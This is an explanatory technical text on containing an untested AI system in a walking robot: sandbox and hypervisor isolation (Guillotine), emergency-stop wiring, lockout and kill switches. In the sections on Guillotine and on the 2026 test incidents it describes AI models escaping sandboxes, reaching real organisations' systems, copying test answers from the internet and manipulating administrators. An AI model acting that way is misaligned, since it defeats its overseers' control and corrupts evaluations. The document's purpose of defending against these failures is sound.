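In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy turned this into a research plan covering seven problems, from predicting what the system might attempt to managing the people around it. They searched a public database of software flaws and found critical ones from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. They proposed layering several dissimilar products so that one flaw wouldn't compromise the whole container.

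They also sorted measures by how much they hinder the work. Light containment, such as a firewall, hinders developers little. Medium containment slows them modestly, and heavy containment includes measures as strict as Yampolskiy's multiple-choice questions. They expected competing developers to reject heavy containment because it would put them behind. This was a fair prediction of the pressure on developers, but the guidelines remained a plan, without a finished container.

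### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes changing the computer itself. It builds on the hypervisor, a program that runs other software in a compartment and decides which hardware that software may use. A hypervisor normally shares a processor with the software it supervises, and traces left in the shared circuits can reveal what the hypervisor is doing. A hostile model might use this information to escape.

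In Guillotine, the model and its supervisor, the hypervisor, run on separate processor cores. (A processor core, unlike the AI core, is a single calculating unit on a chip.) The model cores have their own memory and no wires to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or power it down. They can also prevent the model from creating new program code while it runs, a restriction Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-improvement.

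The model's only channels to the outside are "ports", each of which gives access to one device. To use a network, for example, the model writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request, operates the network device itself if the request is reasonable, and writes the result to the shared memory. It can record every request and result. The model even needs a port to reach the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a large model's calculations. This checking could slow the model considerably, and the paper contains no measurements of the effect.

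Before anybody loads a model, a control console checks that the chips and the hypervisor software are genuine. The console also sets one of six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under supervision | – |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts some ports or records more | Administrators vote |
| 3. Severed | All ports close, but the model cores keep their power so that people can examine them | Administrators vote |
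| 4. Offline | All processor cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables | Administrators vote, and the cables are reconnected |
| 5. Decapitation | The system damages its cables | Somebody replaces the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | None |

The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that Mickens directs, describes Guillotine as air-gapped. That fits the offline level, but at the standard level a model may connect to a network through a filtered, heavily supervised port. For a first start, engineers could begin at the probation level with only the GPU port open.

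The hypervisor cores and the console exchange a heartbeat, and if either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. A cut cable or a crashed console therefore shuts the system down instead of leaving the model running unsupervised. Mickens and colleagues don't specify an interval, but if the console sends one heartbeat per second and one in a million goes missing, the system shuts down by accident about every twelve days. Waiting for three missing heartbeats in a row would almost eliminate these accidental shutdowns if the losses are independent, but would add two seconds to the response.

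Seven administrators share control of the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, because a premature release could be irreversible, while unnecessary isolation usually wastes time. Mickens and colleagues also want the system to withstand a model that has manipulated some of the administrators. If it has won over four, they are one vote short of relaxing the isolation, and the other three can still tighten it, but the protection fails if it has won over five.

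Suppose the model has a 10% chance of persuading each of seven administrators, independently of the others. The chance that it persuades the five needed to relax the isolation is about 1 in 5,700, compared with about 1 in 39 if only three were needed. Real administrators work together and may fall for the same argument, so the true advantage of requiring five votes is smaller.

The low threshold for tightening isolation makes less sense at the top of the scale, where three people could order the destruction of a data centre and no later vote could reverse it. Collecting three votes also takes longer than pressing an emergency stop. The hypervisor can tighten isolation without a vote, but it relies on a program to detect misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues treat this program as a black box, though they sketch several ways to build it, such as checking the model's outputs or its internal calculations.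 The program may be the weakest part of the design, because recognising a dangerous request is much harder than recognising an excessive joint speed.

Mickens and colleagues proposed Guillotine at a 2025 workshop on operating systems. It would need new chips, and nobody has reported building it. The researchers accept that it would make models more expensive to run, and they want regulators to require it for the most dangerous models.

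### Test environments that were not isolated

The isolation failures of 2026 involved much simpler containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Both companies believed it was offline, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The models' instructions also stated they had no internet access.

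Anthropic found the first three cases, which involved six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth case among them, from January. It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. It now attributes the cases partly to the models' reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, but believes none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

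Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional and traces the disclosures by several customers to one test scenario. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* identifies OpenAI as one of those customers. The Record pointed out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that he didn't consider the account a technical report. It is therefore hard to judge how far the mistake spread, but the case does show that one tester's mistake can affect several developers.

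The Hugging Face breach was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment. According to The Stack, an OpenAI engineer had given a public talk two weeks earlier about the measures meant to prevent almost exactly this. The engineers had thought about the danger, but their design had a weakness they didn't know about.

Other developers had similar problems. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, Meta confirmed a breach after a comparable testing error, and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got around its restrictions and copied test answers from the internet. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. The institute still paused its riskiest hacking tests.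 AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

### Testing the isolation from inside and outside

Engineers can find an ordinary open connection in seconds by trying to connect themselves, but they can't rely on the model's behaviour to reveal one. Irregular says the incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of seeing nothing unusual in 300 runs is about 97%.

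The first test should run on the core itself, before anyone loads the model. An engineer runs a short script with the same rights the model will have. The script looks for network devices and radios, tries to look up a website's address, and tries to contact a test server on the internet and the other computers in the building. The test server should belong to the engineers so that they can see whether anything arrives, because some connections carry data out but block the reply, and the script alone would record those as failed connections.

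Another engineer tests from outside, using a laptop on the office network to search for the core and then scanning for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals near the robot. The records of the building's network equipment should show no traffic from the core during the test. As with the motor cables, the tests prove little unless the engineers have also seen them detect a deliberate connection, with an ordinary laptop in place of the core.

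Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People closely supervise this test, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it escapes. The test can reveal flaws that a simple script would miss, but it requires a running model, so it can't replace the checks before the first start.

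As a further precaution, Anthropic recommends giving the model an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if somebody has left a network cable connected, whereas a model that has wrongly been told it has no access may mistake a real computer for part of the exercise.

Isolation can also change between runs. Irregular plans to recheck its scenarios before each run, partly because a made-up company name may later become a real web address. SC Media's commentary suggests recording the configuration of every evaluation, so that a customer can check months later whether a fault affected its tests. For the robot, a photograph of every socket and a saved copy of the script's results would be a sufficient record.

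### Whether a sealed system is useful

A sealed system can't do much of what people build AI for, such as looking up information for users. Isolation may also make tests less accurate. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic hacking test, because real attackers use the internet. Without it, testers might underestimate what a model could do after release.

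In 2017, Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment is not a long-term solution, and described it as a tool for testing systems until developers can make them safe by other means. Scientists take a similar position in an open letter reported by InfoCom. Its 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask developers to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet as an initial default. They also accept that some models will remain connected, and ask developers to weigh what they allow those models to do.

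The answer is convincing for the first tests, because the walking robot doesn't need the internet to stand up and a model that writes programs can use a local copy of the software it needs. It is less convincing for later tests, because good behaviour in isolation is limited evidence of how a system will behave once connected. Engineers will eventually have to open a link to test that. They can open one link at a time, starting with the narrowest one the next test needs, and repeat the inside and outside checks to confirm that nothing else has opened.

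## Wiring the manual power cutout

Once engineers have connected the motors or opened a data link, they need a quick way to cut the power. The simplest manual cutout is a hand-operated switch in the battery lead, but on the walking robot somebody would have to reach past moving legs to turn it. Engineers can solve this by putting two devices in series in the motor branch. One is the hand-operated switch, which they open before working on the robot. The other is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty relays that open when somebody presses an emergency stop button a few metres away.

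### From the button to the motors

The button doesn't carry the motor current, which can reach 100 A. It interrupts a small control current, and other components then break the power line:

1. The button has two normally closed contacts, which let current through until somebody presses it. Each contact belongs to its own circuit, or channel.
2. A safety relay sends a small current at 24 V through each channel. The relay may be a separate module or part of the safety controller.
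3. While both currents return, the safety relay also feeds the coils of the two contactors. Each coil holds its contacts closed against a spring.
4. The motor current flows from the battery through both contactors in turn and on to the drives.
5. When somebody presses the button, both control currents stop. The safety relay releases the coils, the springs open the contactors, and the drives lose their supply.

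Either contactor can break the line alone, so the drives lose their supply even if the other one sticks.

With normally closed contacts, pressing the button interrupts a control current. A broken wire, a loose plug or a dead 24 V supply also interrupts it, so the robot stops and the engineers look for the fault. The external stop input on Husarion's Panther robot works this way. The drawback is an occasional false stop, which matters more on a robot that falls over when its legs lose power. With normally open contacts, pressing the button would start the current instead. This would work just as well at installation, but if a wire broke later, nobody would notice until the button failed in an emergency.

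Normally closed contacts don't protect against a short circuit. If a chair leg crushes the cable and the two wires of a channel touch, the current bypasses the button and that channel never opens. The other channel still stops the robot, but the engineers have lost their backup without knowing it. The safety relay should compare the channels and block a reset if only one has opened, but engineers can't assume that it does. The emergency stop software in PLCnext, an industrial control platform, doesn't detect short circuits between channels and leaves this check to the user.

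Standard Bots' *Safety*, a chapter in the manual for a robot arm, is unclear about whether a single broken wire stops the arm. One passage states that if either input of a pair falls below 24 V, the control box treats the pair as off, which should trigger the stop. Another states that a break in one wire makes the system flag a wiring fault "rather than producing a false E-Stop". An engineer can check by unplugging one wire while the arm moves slowly. If the arm keeps moving, the emergency stop then depends on the one remaining channel.

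Contacts can also weld together. In an emergency stop button, a rigid part pushes the contacts apart, so the force of the hand can break a light weld. PLCnext lists this "positive opening" among the requirements of ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard. A contactor relies only on a spring to open its contacts, and the spring may not be strong enough to break a weld.

Contactors are most likely to weld as they close. The drives contain capacitors, which store charge to smooth the supply, and an empty capacitor behaves almost like a short circuit. If a 48 V battery and its wiring have a resistance of 0.02 Ω, the current can peak at 2,400 A. To prevent this, engineers can charge the capacitors through a 10 Ω resistor, which limits the current to 4.8 A, and close the contactors about half a second later. They should also choose contactors rated for direct current. Mains current falls to zero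 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put out the arc between opening contacts, but battery current doesn't.

To detect a weld, engineers use contactors with an extra contact that closes only when the main contacts are open. The safety relay checks that both extra contacts are closed before it allows a restart. If one contactor has welded shut, its extra contact stays open and the robot won't start.

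### Latching and resetting

Pressing the button locks it in position. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide to the standard, says that the machine's instructions must tell people to find out why the button was pressed before releasing it. On the walking robot, this means saving the logs and looking at the legs before anyone twists the button back.

The standard doesn't cover accidental resets, which are especially dangerous when several people work on one machine. Some buttons need a key to release them, but the standard now discourages these because a key left in the button can injure the hand that hits it. IDEC recommends a button that accepts padlocks, so that each person can add a lock after pressing it.

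A separate reset button can also fail. According to Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, ISO 13849-1 specifies that the reset takes effect when the person releases the button and the signal ends. If the button jams or its wire touches a live one, the signal starts but never ends, so no reset occurs. Schneider Electric's function resets when the signal starts, so engineers who use it need to add protection against these faults. PLCnext provides a separate software block for resetting on release.

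Resetting the cutout must not restart the robot. If the AI core kept running during the stop, it may still be commanding a position that the knee never reached, and the knee would jump as soon as its motor had power. Engineers can avoid this by letting the reset close only the contactors, while safe torque off keeps the motors from producing torque. A separate start button then releases the motors, but only if the safety controller finds every commanded joint position within, say, 2° of the measured one.

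The Panther can also reset itself as soon as someone releases the emergency button. Husarion describes this setting as the least safe, and it is a poor choice for an untested core.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes the motors under power and cuts the power once the machine has stopped. Category 2 brakes them under power and leaves the power on afterwards.

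A category 0 stop relies on the fewest working parts, but it lets a moving joint coast. Suppose the robot's knee is turning at 10 radians per second and friction slows it by 20 radians per second every second. The knee would need half a second and 143° to stop, so it would probably hit the end of its range first. If the motor brakes ten times as hard as friction, the knee stops in 0.05 seconds after turning 14°. Category 1 is better when coasting is dangerous, provided that the braking works.

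If the AI core calculates the braking movement, an emergency stop relies on the component that may have caused the emergency. The drives or the safety controller should do the braking instead, and a timer should cut the torque even if the joint is still moving. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE, matches category 1 with a time-controlled function of this kind. If braking fails, the timer limits how long the torque stays on, but the joint still coasts, so people have to keep clear.

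The *Glossary* from robot-arm maker Universal Robots assigns a category 0 stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or its safety controls develop a fault. This is sensible because a robot with faulty safety controls can't be relied on to brake properly. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm stays on that path as it slows down.

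Category 2 suits a planned pause, such as holding a posture while an engineer reads a sensor. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for stopping when there is danger. The motors still have power, so a single wrong command could restart them.

A Category 1 stop takes time. Standard Bots says cutting the arm's power can take up to 0.6 seconds after someone presses a wired button, and up to 1.6 seconds from a tablet, depending on the network. If the walking robot had the same delays and kept moving at 1.5 m/s, it would travel 0.9 metres with the wired button and 2.4 metres with the tablet.

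Category 0 is a reasonable choice for the first tests because the support frame carries the robot's weight and nobody needs to stand within reach of its legs.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 13850, which applies to nearly all machines, requires a red button without text, on a yellow background where practicable, because people recognise the colours faster than they read a label. IDEC adds that a hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, with one at each control station and wherever people work on the machine, unless the risk assessment shows otherwise. At least one button must be permanently available on the machine if the others are on detachable or wireless controls.

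The button normally has to stop the whole machine, though the standard allows separate zones if stopping everything would create another danger. In the walking robot's test room, the button should also switch off any tool on the relay outputs, but it must not make the support frame's hoist lower the robot. Similarly, ISO says magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep working after a stop. It also forbids the emergency stop from interfering with measures such as suppressing a fire or releasing a trapped person.

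ISO's *Robotics* (2025), known as ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots in workplaces that exclude the public. It has separate clauses for normal stops, for emergency stops, and for protective stops, which a sensor or safety controller can trigger without a person. Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee behind the standard, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in the 2011 edition.

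IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026), by another member of the robotics committee, lists the default reliability levels in the companion standard, ISO 10218-2. The emergency stop needs performance level c, which is also the minimum in ISO 13850, and the protective stop needs level d. The emergency stop's level is lower because it is only a backup. On the walking robot, the safety controller uses the same drives for both stops, so those drives must meet level d anyway. The normal stop is there partly so that people don't wear out the emergency stop by using it at the end of every shift.

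ISO 10218-1 is a poor fit for a walking robot because it excludes service robots, consumer products and the hazards of mobility when a robot is part of a mobile platform. Engineers can still use its stopping functions, but following the standard wouldn't show that a walking robot is safe.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, legally requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Its other emergency stop requirements largely match those of ISO 13850, a voluntary standard, including an exception for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its actuators. If the power must stay on for operational reasons, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor that they remain stopped.

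The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including some that learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A core that can raise its own torque limit would therefore be a legal problem as well as a technical one. A power interruption must not cause an unexpected start or let a moving part fall, which is difficult to ensure in a machine that needs power to stand.

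The EU listed the 2025 robot standards in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can presume that a robot meets the requirements they cover, but the listing is under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces.

### Choosing which power to cut

An emergency stop on the walking robot could cut the motor branch of the battery, the computer branch or both.

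| Power cut | What keeps running | What the engineers lose | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors only | AI core, logs and the core's cooling | Powered braking and the robot's posture | The core can still use any data link or accessory that has power |
| AI core only | Drives and motors | Unsaved logs and everything in the core's memory | A drive may keep following its last command |
| Both | Only parts with their own supply | Logs, braking, cooling and live readings | The legs coast or drop, and nobody can see what the core was doing |

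Cutting only the core's power is usually the wrong response to a dangerous movement, because if the core's last command was to push with the left leg, the drive may keep pushing. Engineers should set each drive to stop if it receives no new command for a short time, such as 20 milliseconds, and test this by switching off the core while the robot hangs from its frame.

A moving robot is better wired with an emergency stop that cuts the motors and a separate kill switch that cuts both branches. After an emergency stop, the engineers can examine the core while it is still running. If they suspect that it is sending data somewhere, they can use the kill switch and accept the loss of whatever is in the core's memory.

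Engineers can reduce the log data lost in a sudden power cut by saving the logs more often. The robot's joints produce 144,000 bytes of readings per second. If the core saves them once a second, a cut can erase the entire last second, which is probably the one the engineers most want to see. If it sends them to the laptop every 10 milliseconds, the cut erases about 1,440 bytes. A short delay before the core loses power would also protect the logs, but it would let a misbehaving model run for that much longer.

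Cooling should be on the same branch as the part it cools. If the core's fan is on the motor branch, an emergency stop that cuts the motors also stops the fan while the core keeps running, and the computer that holds the evidence overheats. Suppose the core produces 150 watts of heat and has a 300 g aluminium heat sink, which stores about 270 joules per degree. Without the fan, the heat sink would warm by roughly half a degree per second and go from 60 °C to 100 °C in a little over a minute.

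On the Panther, an optional setting makes the emergency button switch off the entire robot. Husarion leaves this setting off by default and warns that after such a shutdown, users have no control over the robot until it has restarted. The EU regulation similarly allows some circuits to stay connected when a machine is isolated for maintenance, for example to hold parts or protect information, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect the operator.

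### Energy that remains after the cut

Opening one switch rarely removes all the energy from a machine. The walking robot and its test equipment have five energy sources to check.

| Source | What it can still do | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's battery | Keep the wires live as far as the open switch | Unplug it and cover its terminals |
| A backup supply for the core | Run the computer for several minutes | Put the cutout between the backup supply and the core |
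| Power through a network cable | Run a small computer or a camera | Unplug the cable, or use network equipment that doesn't supply power |
| Motors that somebody or something turns | Generate a voltage and start a drive's electronics | Lower the legs and block them |
| Capacitors | Move a joint briefly or burn somebody through a dropped tool | Discharge them, then measure the voltage |

Network cables can also carry power, which is easy to overlook because people think of them as data connections. The most powerful version of the common standard, Power over Ethernet, delivers about 71 watts, more than many small computers need. A core could therefore keep running after somebody has opened both branches of its battery circuit.

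A motor generates electricity when something turns it. If it produces 0.3 volts for every radian per second and drives the knee through a 9:1 gearbox, an engineer who swings the knee at 5 radians per second produces 5 × 9 × 0.3 = 13.5 V. That may be enough to start the drive's electronics while the engineer is holding the leg.

Capacitors are the most predictable source. If those on the robot's 48 V supply have a total capacitance of 10 millifarads (mF), they hold ½ × 0.01 × 48² ≈ 11.5 joules. This is more than the kinetic energy of the whole robot walking at 0.5 m/s. A bleed resistor across the supply turns the energy into heat. The voltage after t seconds is

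V = 48 × e^(−t/RC),

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. With a 100 Ω resistor, RC is 100 × 0.01 = 1 second. The voltage therefore falls below 5 V after ln(48 ÷ 5) ≈ 2.3 seconds, and the engineers can allow ten seconds before they touch a terminal. They still need to measure the voltage, because a broken resistor looks just like a working one. While the robot is running, the resistor wastes 48² ÷ 100 ≈ 23 watts. Some designs connect it only when the contactors open, which saves power but adds another contact that can fail.

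During a category 1 stop, the braking motors turn some of the movement into electricity, which normally flows back into the battery. If the contactors open before the motors stop, this electricity can only go into the capacitors. A leg swinging with 31 joules could in the worst case raise the capacitors' stored energy to 42.5 joules and their voltage to √(2 × 42.5 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 92 V, enough to destroy drives designed for 48 V. The contactors should therefore open after the motors have stopped, or the designers should fit a resistor to absorb the braking energy.

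A computer that runs from the mains also outlasts the cut by a moment, because its power supply contains capacitors. Consider a supply with 2 mF that can keep working while its internal voltage falls from 400 V to 300 V. It can deliver

½ × 0.002 × (400² − 300²) = 70 joules,

which carries a 3 kW load for 70 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.023 seconds, or 23 milliseconds, ignoring losses. This is useful for riding out a flicker in the mains. It also means that the computer can send almost 3 megabytes over a gigabit link after somebody has opened the switch. If the computer is nearly idle and draws only 300 watts, it has ten times as long.

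When this supply shuts down, its capacitors still hold 90 joules at 300 V, which can kill. A 100,000 Ω bleed resistor takes about six minutes to bring them down to 50 V, so the lights going out does not mean the case is safe to open.

### Keeping the power off during work

An engineer with a hand inside the robot's knee needs to know that nobody will switch the power back on. Lockout means padlocking the cutout in its off position, and tagout means attaching a warning label instead. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the US federal rule for this work, excludes push buttons from isolating devices, so even a padlocked emergency stop button can't replace the hand-operated switch.

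The rule covers setting up and adjusting a machine as well as repairs, and it prescribes an order of steps. On the walking robot, they would be:

1. The engineer identifies every energy source and how to control it, including the capacitors and any raised leg.
2. The engineer lowers the legs and shuts the robot down in the normal way, which also saves the logs.
3. The engineer opens the hand-operated switch and disconnects any other supply.
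4. Each person who will work on the robot attaches a personal padlock and keeps the key.
5. The engineer waits for the capacitors to discharge and blocks any part that could fall.
6. The engineer measures the voltage and tries to start the robot, to confirm that nothing happens.

If three people are working on the robot, each can put a padlock on a clasp that holds the switch open. The power can't come back until all three have finished. Normally, only the person who attached a lock may remove it. If that person has gone home, the employer has to follow a special procedure to remove the lock, including checking that the person has left and making sure they know it's gone before they resume work.

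A padlock also protects people if the AI core sends a start command, whether because of a programming error or because the model chose to, since software cannot turn a padlocked switch.

OSHA treats tags as weaker protection because they don't physically hold the switch, and it requires employers to teach people that a tag can create a false sense of security. If the switch can take a lock, an employer who uses only tags must show that they protect people as well as a lock would, for example by also removing part of the circuit. The EU regulation requires lockable isolating switches if reconnection could endanger somebody, or if the operator can't check from every accessible position that the power is still off. Both sets of rules accept unplugging equipment under certain conditions. OSHA requires the person doing the work to have exclusive control of the plug.

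During a first start, people often switch between working on the system and testing it, and they are tempted to leave the locks off. OSHA requires them to clear away tools, move everyone out of the area and remove the locks before they turn the power on for a test. If they then need to adjust something, they must switch the power off and repeat the full lockout. Ten adjustments a day, at five minutes per lockout, take 50 minutes. A second employee must also inspect the procedure at least once a year, which seems too infrequent for a robot whose wiring changes every week.

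### Faults that stay hidden

A cutout can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. A contactor may have welded shut, or somebody may have left a bypass in place after a test, and the robot will still work normally. If only one channel or contactor has failed, the button still stops the robot, so an ordinary test would not reveal the fault.

Engineers should therefore test the parts separately. They open each of the button's channels in turn and check that the safety relay releases both contactors. They then bridge one contactor's contacts with a test lead, press the button and check that the other contactor breaks the supply, then repeat the test with the contactors swapped. They must remove the lead afterwards, so it helps to use a bright red one and count it back into the toolbox. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions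 where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed for the tests.

How often to test depends on how quickly faults occur. Suppose that dangerous hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and that engineers test the cutout at intervals of T hours. Just after a successful test, the chance of a fault is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It therefore rises steadily from zero to λT just before the next test, and its average over the interval is

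mean chance of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2.

With one fault in a million hours, λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly testing gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00438, or about 0.44%. A month has about 730 hours, so monthly testing gives 0.000365, or about 0.037%. A cutout tested yearly would fail about four times if it were needed at 1,000 random moments.

The formula assumes that the cutout has a single channel, that every test finds every hidden fault, that engineers repair faults before they use the robot again, and that emergencies are no more likely when the cutout has failed. The assumption about the tests is the easiest to get wrong. If a monthly test misses a tenth of the faults and those remain for the robot's ten-year life, they contribute 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.44%. The total is then about 0.47%, slightly worse than with a thorough test once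 a year.

Two channels help a great deal if they fail independently. The cutout then fails only if both channels have failed, and the mean chance of this is about (λT)² ÷ 3. With yearly testing, that is 0.0026%, compared with 0.44% for one channel. However, a single cause can disable both, such as water in the button or a batch of bad contactors. If 5% of faults affect both channels, they add 0.05 × 0.44% ≈ 0.022% to the chance of failure, more than eight times the contribution from independent faults. A third identical channel would do little to reduce the risk from shared faults. Using contactors from two manufacturers, or combining contactors with safe torque off, would reduce it more.

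A constant fault rate is also a doubtful assumption for a new robot, because wiring mistakes are present from the start. Engineers should test the complete cutout on the morning of the first start and again after any change to the wiring. For an eight-hour session, the single-channel formula then gives a mean chance of failure of 10⁻⁶ × 8 ÷ 2, or one in 250,000, which makes the person at the button much more likely to fail than the contactors.

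## The kill switch held by a person

A person holding a switch can fail in more ways than a contactor can. They may look away, freeze, drop the switch or faint, and the switch's design determines whether the robot then stops. With a moving robot, stopping the motion is more urgent than shutting down the whole system, so the handheld switch is usually the emergency stop, and the kill switch for the whole system is kept nearby.

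### Four forms of switch

The simplest kill switch is a fixed button on a wall or post. It has no battery to charge and everyone knows where it is, but somebody has to stand next to it, because walking even two steps to it can take longer than the rest of the shutdown.

A wired pendant is a hand-held box with a stop button, attached to a cable so that the holder can carry it around. It suits a robot that hangs from a support frame. Once the robot walks freely, its legs can catch the cable, and the cable's length keeps the holder close enough for the robot to fall on them.

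A three-position enabling device is a spring-loaded switch that lets a robot move only while the holder squeezes it halfway. It blocks motion when released or squeezed hard. The third position exists because frightened people may clench their hands instead of letting go, and a switch with only two positions would then keep the robot moving. The switch passes back through the middle position as the hand relaxes from a hard squeeze, so it must not permit motion again until the holder has fully released it and squeezed it halfway again.

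Holding the device in its middle position allows the robot to move, but squeezing it should never start a movement. Releasing it does not latch the robot in a stopped state as an emergency stop does. Holding the middle position is tiring, and if the holder's grip slips every twenty minutes and the robot falls each time, somebody will soon tape the device in that position. An enabling device therefore works best for short jobs close to the robot, such as adjusting a knee, while the frame carries the robot's weight.

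A radio stop is a hand-held transmitter with a button. It sends a regular message, called a heartbeat, to a receiver on the robot, and the receiver stops the robot if the heartbeat is missing for too long. Suppose the transmitter sends a message every 20 milliseconds and the receiver stops the robot after five missing messages in a row, or 0.1 seconds. If 1% of messages are lost independently, this will happen by accident about once in six years of continuous use. If the receiver stopped the robot after only two missing messages, accidental stops would happen about every 200 seconds. Real losses come in clumps, for example when somebody stands between the transmitter and the robot, so engineers should measure them in the test room.

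| Form | Holder lets go | Holder panics | Holder faints | Signal or cable fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed button | Nobody holds it | The robot keeps moving if the person runs past the button | The robot keeps moving until someone else presses | A broken wire stops the robot |
| Wired pendant with a stop button | The robot keeps moving | The robot keeps moving if the holder drops the pendant | The robot keeps moving | A broken cable stops the robot |
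| Three-position enabling device | The robot stops | The robot stops if the hand opens or clenches, but not if it freezes | The robot normally stops as the grip relaxes | A broken cable stops the robot |
| Radio stop with heartbeat | The robot keeps moving | The robot keeps moving if the holder drops the transmitter | The robot keeps moving while the transmitter works | The robot stops after the time-out |

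The table assumes normally closed contacts, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. Only the enabling device responds to the holder's condition. A heartbeat signal shows that the transmitter is working, and it would continue even if the engineer dropped the transmitter and lost consciousness.

A radio stop also brings back a wireless link that the engineers removed when they isolated the AI core. They can limit the risk by connecting the receiver only to the safety controller and by choosing a receiver that can only permit or stop motion. The receiver must respond only to its own transmitter, or a neighbouring team's heartbeat signal could keep the robot running. Spare transmitters belong in a locked drawer, because in an emergency somebody may grab one that isn't paired with the robot and be unable to stop it.

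During the robot's first movements on the frame, the holder needs only a wired button, and anyone working on the legs needs only an enabling device. Once the robot leaves the frame, the holder can switch to a radio stop, and everyone else can use a fixed button by the door.

### How Spot's software stop works

The four-legged robot Spot has a documented heartbeat stop that runs over an ordinary data network. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how one or more computers away from the robot must keep confirming that they can communicate with it. Each of these computers runs an "endpoint", the program that does the confirming. The set-up has three steps:

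1. A computer sends the robot a configuration, which lists exactly how many endpoints to expect and how long each may stay silent.
2. Each endpoint registers under its place in the configuration.
3. Each endpoint checks in, and continues to do so at intervals shorter than its time-out.

The motors can receive power only if the configuration is valid, every endpoint has registered, every endpoint permits motion, and none has exceeded its time-out. If the engineers configure three laptops and only two have checked in, the motors stay off. Boston Dynamics says that during operation the robot turns off motor power if an endpoint fails to check in or withdraws its permission.

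At each check-in, the robot sends a number, and the endpoint must return it with every binary digit flipped, so that 0110 becomes 1001. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer. The first check-in always fails because the endpoint hasn't yet received a number, and programmers can ignore that error. The exchange prevents a program that just repeats an old message from keeping the robot running. Any program can flip the digits, so the exchange doesn't work as a password.

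With every check-in, the endpoint also sets one of three stop levels:

| Stop level | Effect |
|---|---|
| CUT | The robot cuts motor power immediately |
| SETTLE_THEN_CUT | The robot tries to stop and sit down, then cuts motor power |
| NONE | The endpoint permits motor power but doesn't turn it on |

The robot can move only when every endpoint allows it, so any one endpoint can stop it. Extra endpoints let more people stop the robot but also cause more accidental stops. If each laptop loses its connection for longer than the time-out once every ten hours, a robot with three laptops stops by accident about every 3 hours and 20 minutes.

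People may respond to these interruptions by lengthening the time-out. Boston Dynamics allows up to 65,530 seconds for the endpoint whose communications the robot's firmware checks, so a robot could keep motor power for about 18 hours after losing contact. Even a five-second time-out lets a robot walking at 1.5 m/s travel 7.5 metres before the stop begins. Pressing the stop works immediately if the connection is working, but engineers should plan for the connection failing just before somebody presses it.

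Boston Dynamics calls the service a "software stop" and a secondary keep-alive mechanism. The stop depends on a program on the laptop, the laptop's operating system, the network and a program on the robot. If the laptop freezes, the time-out will eventually trigger, but a fault in the robot's software might prevent the robot from acting on the message.

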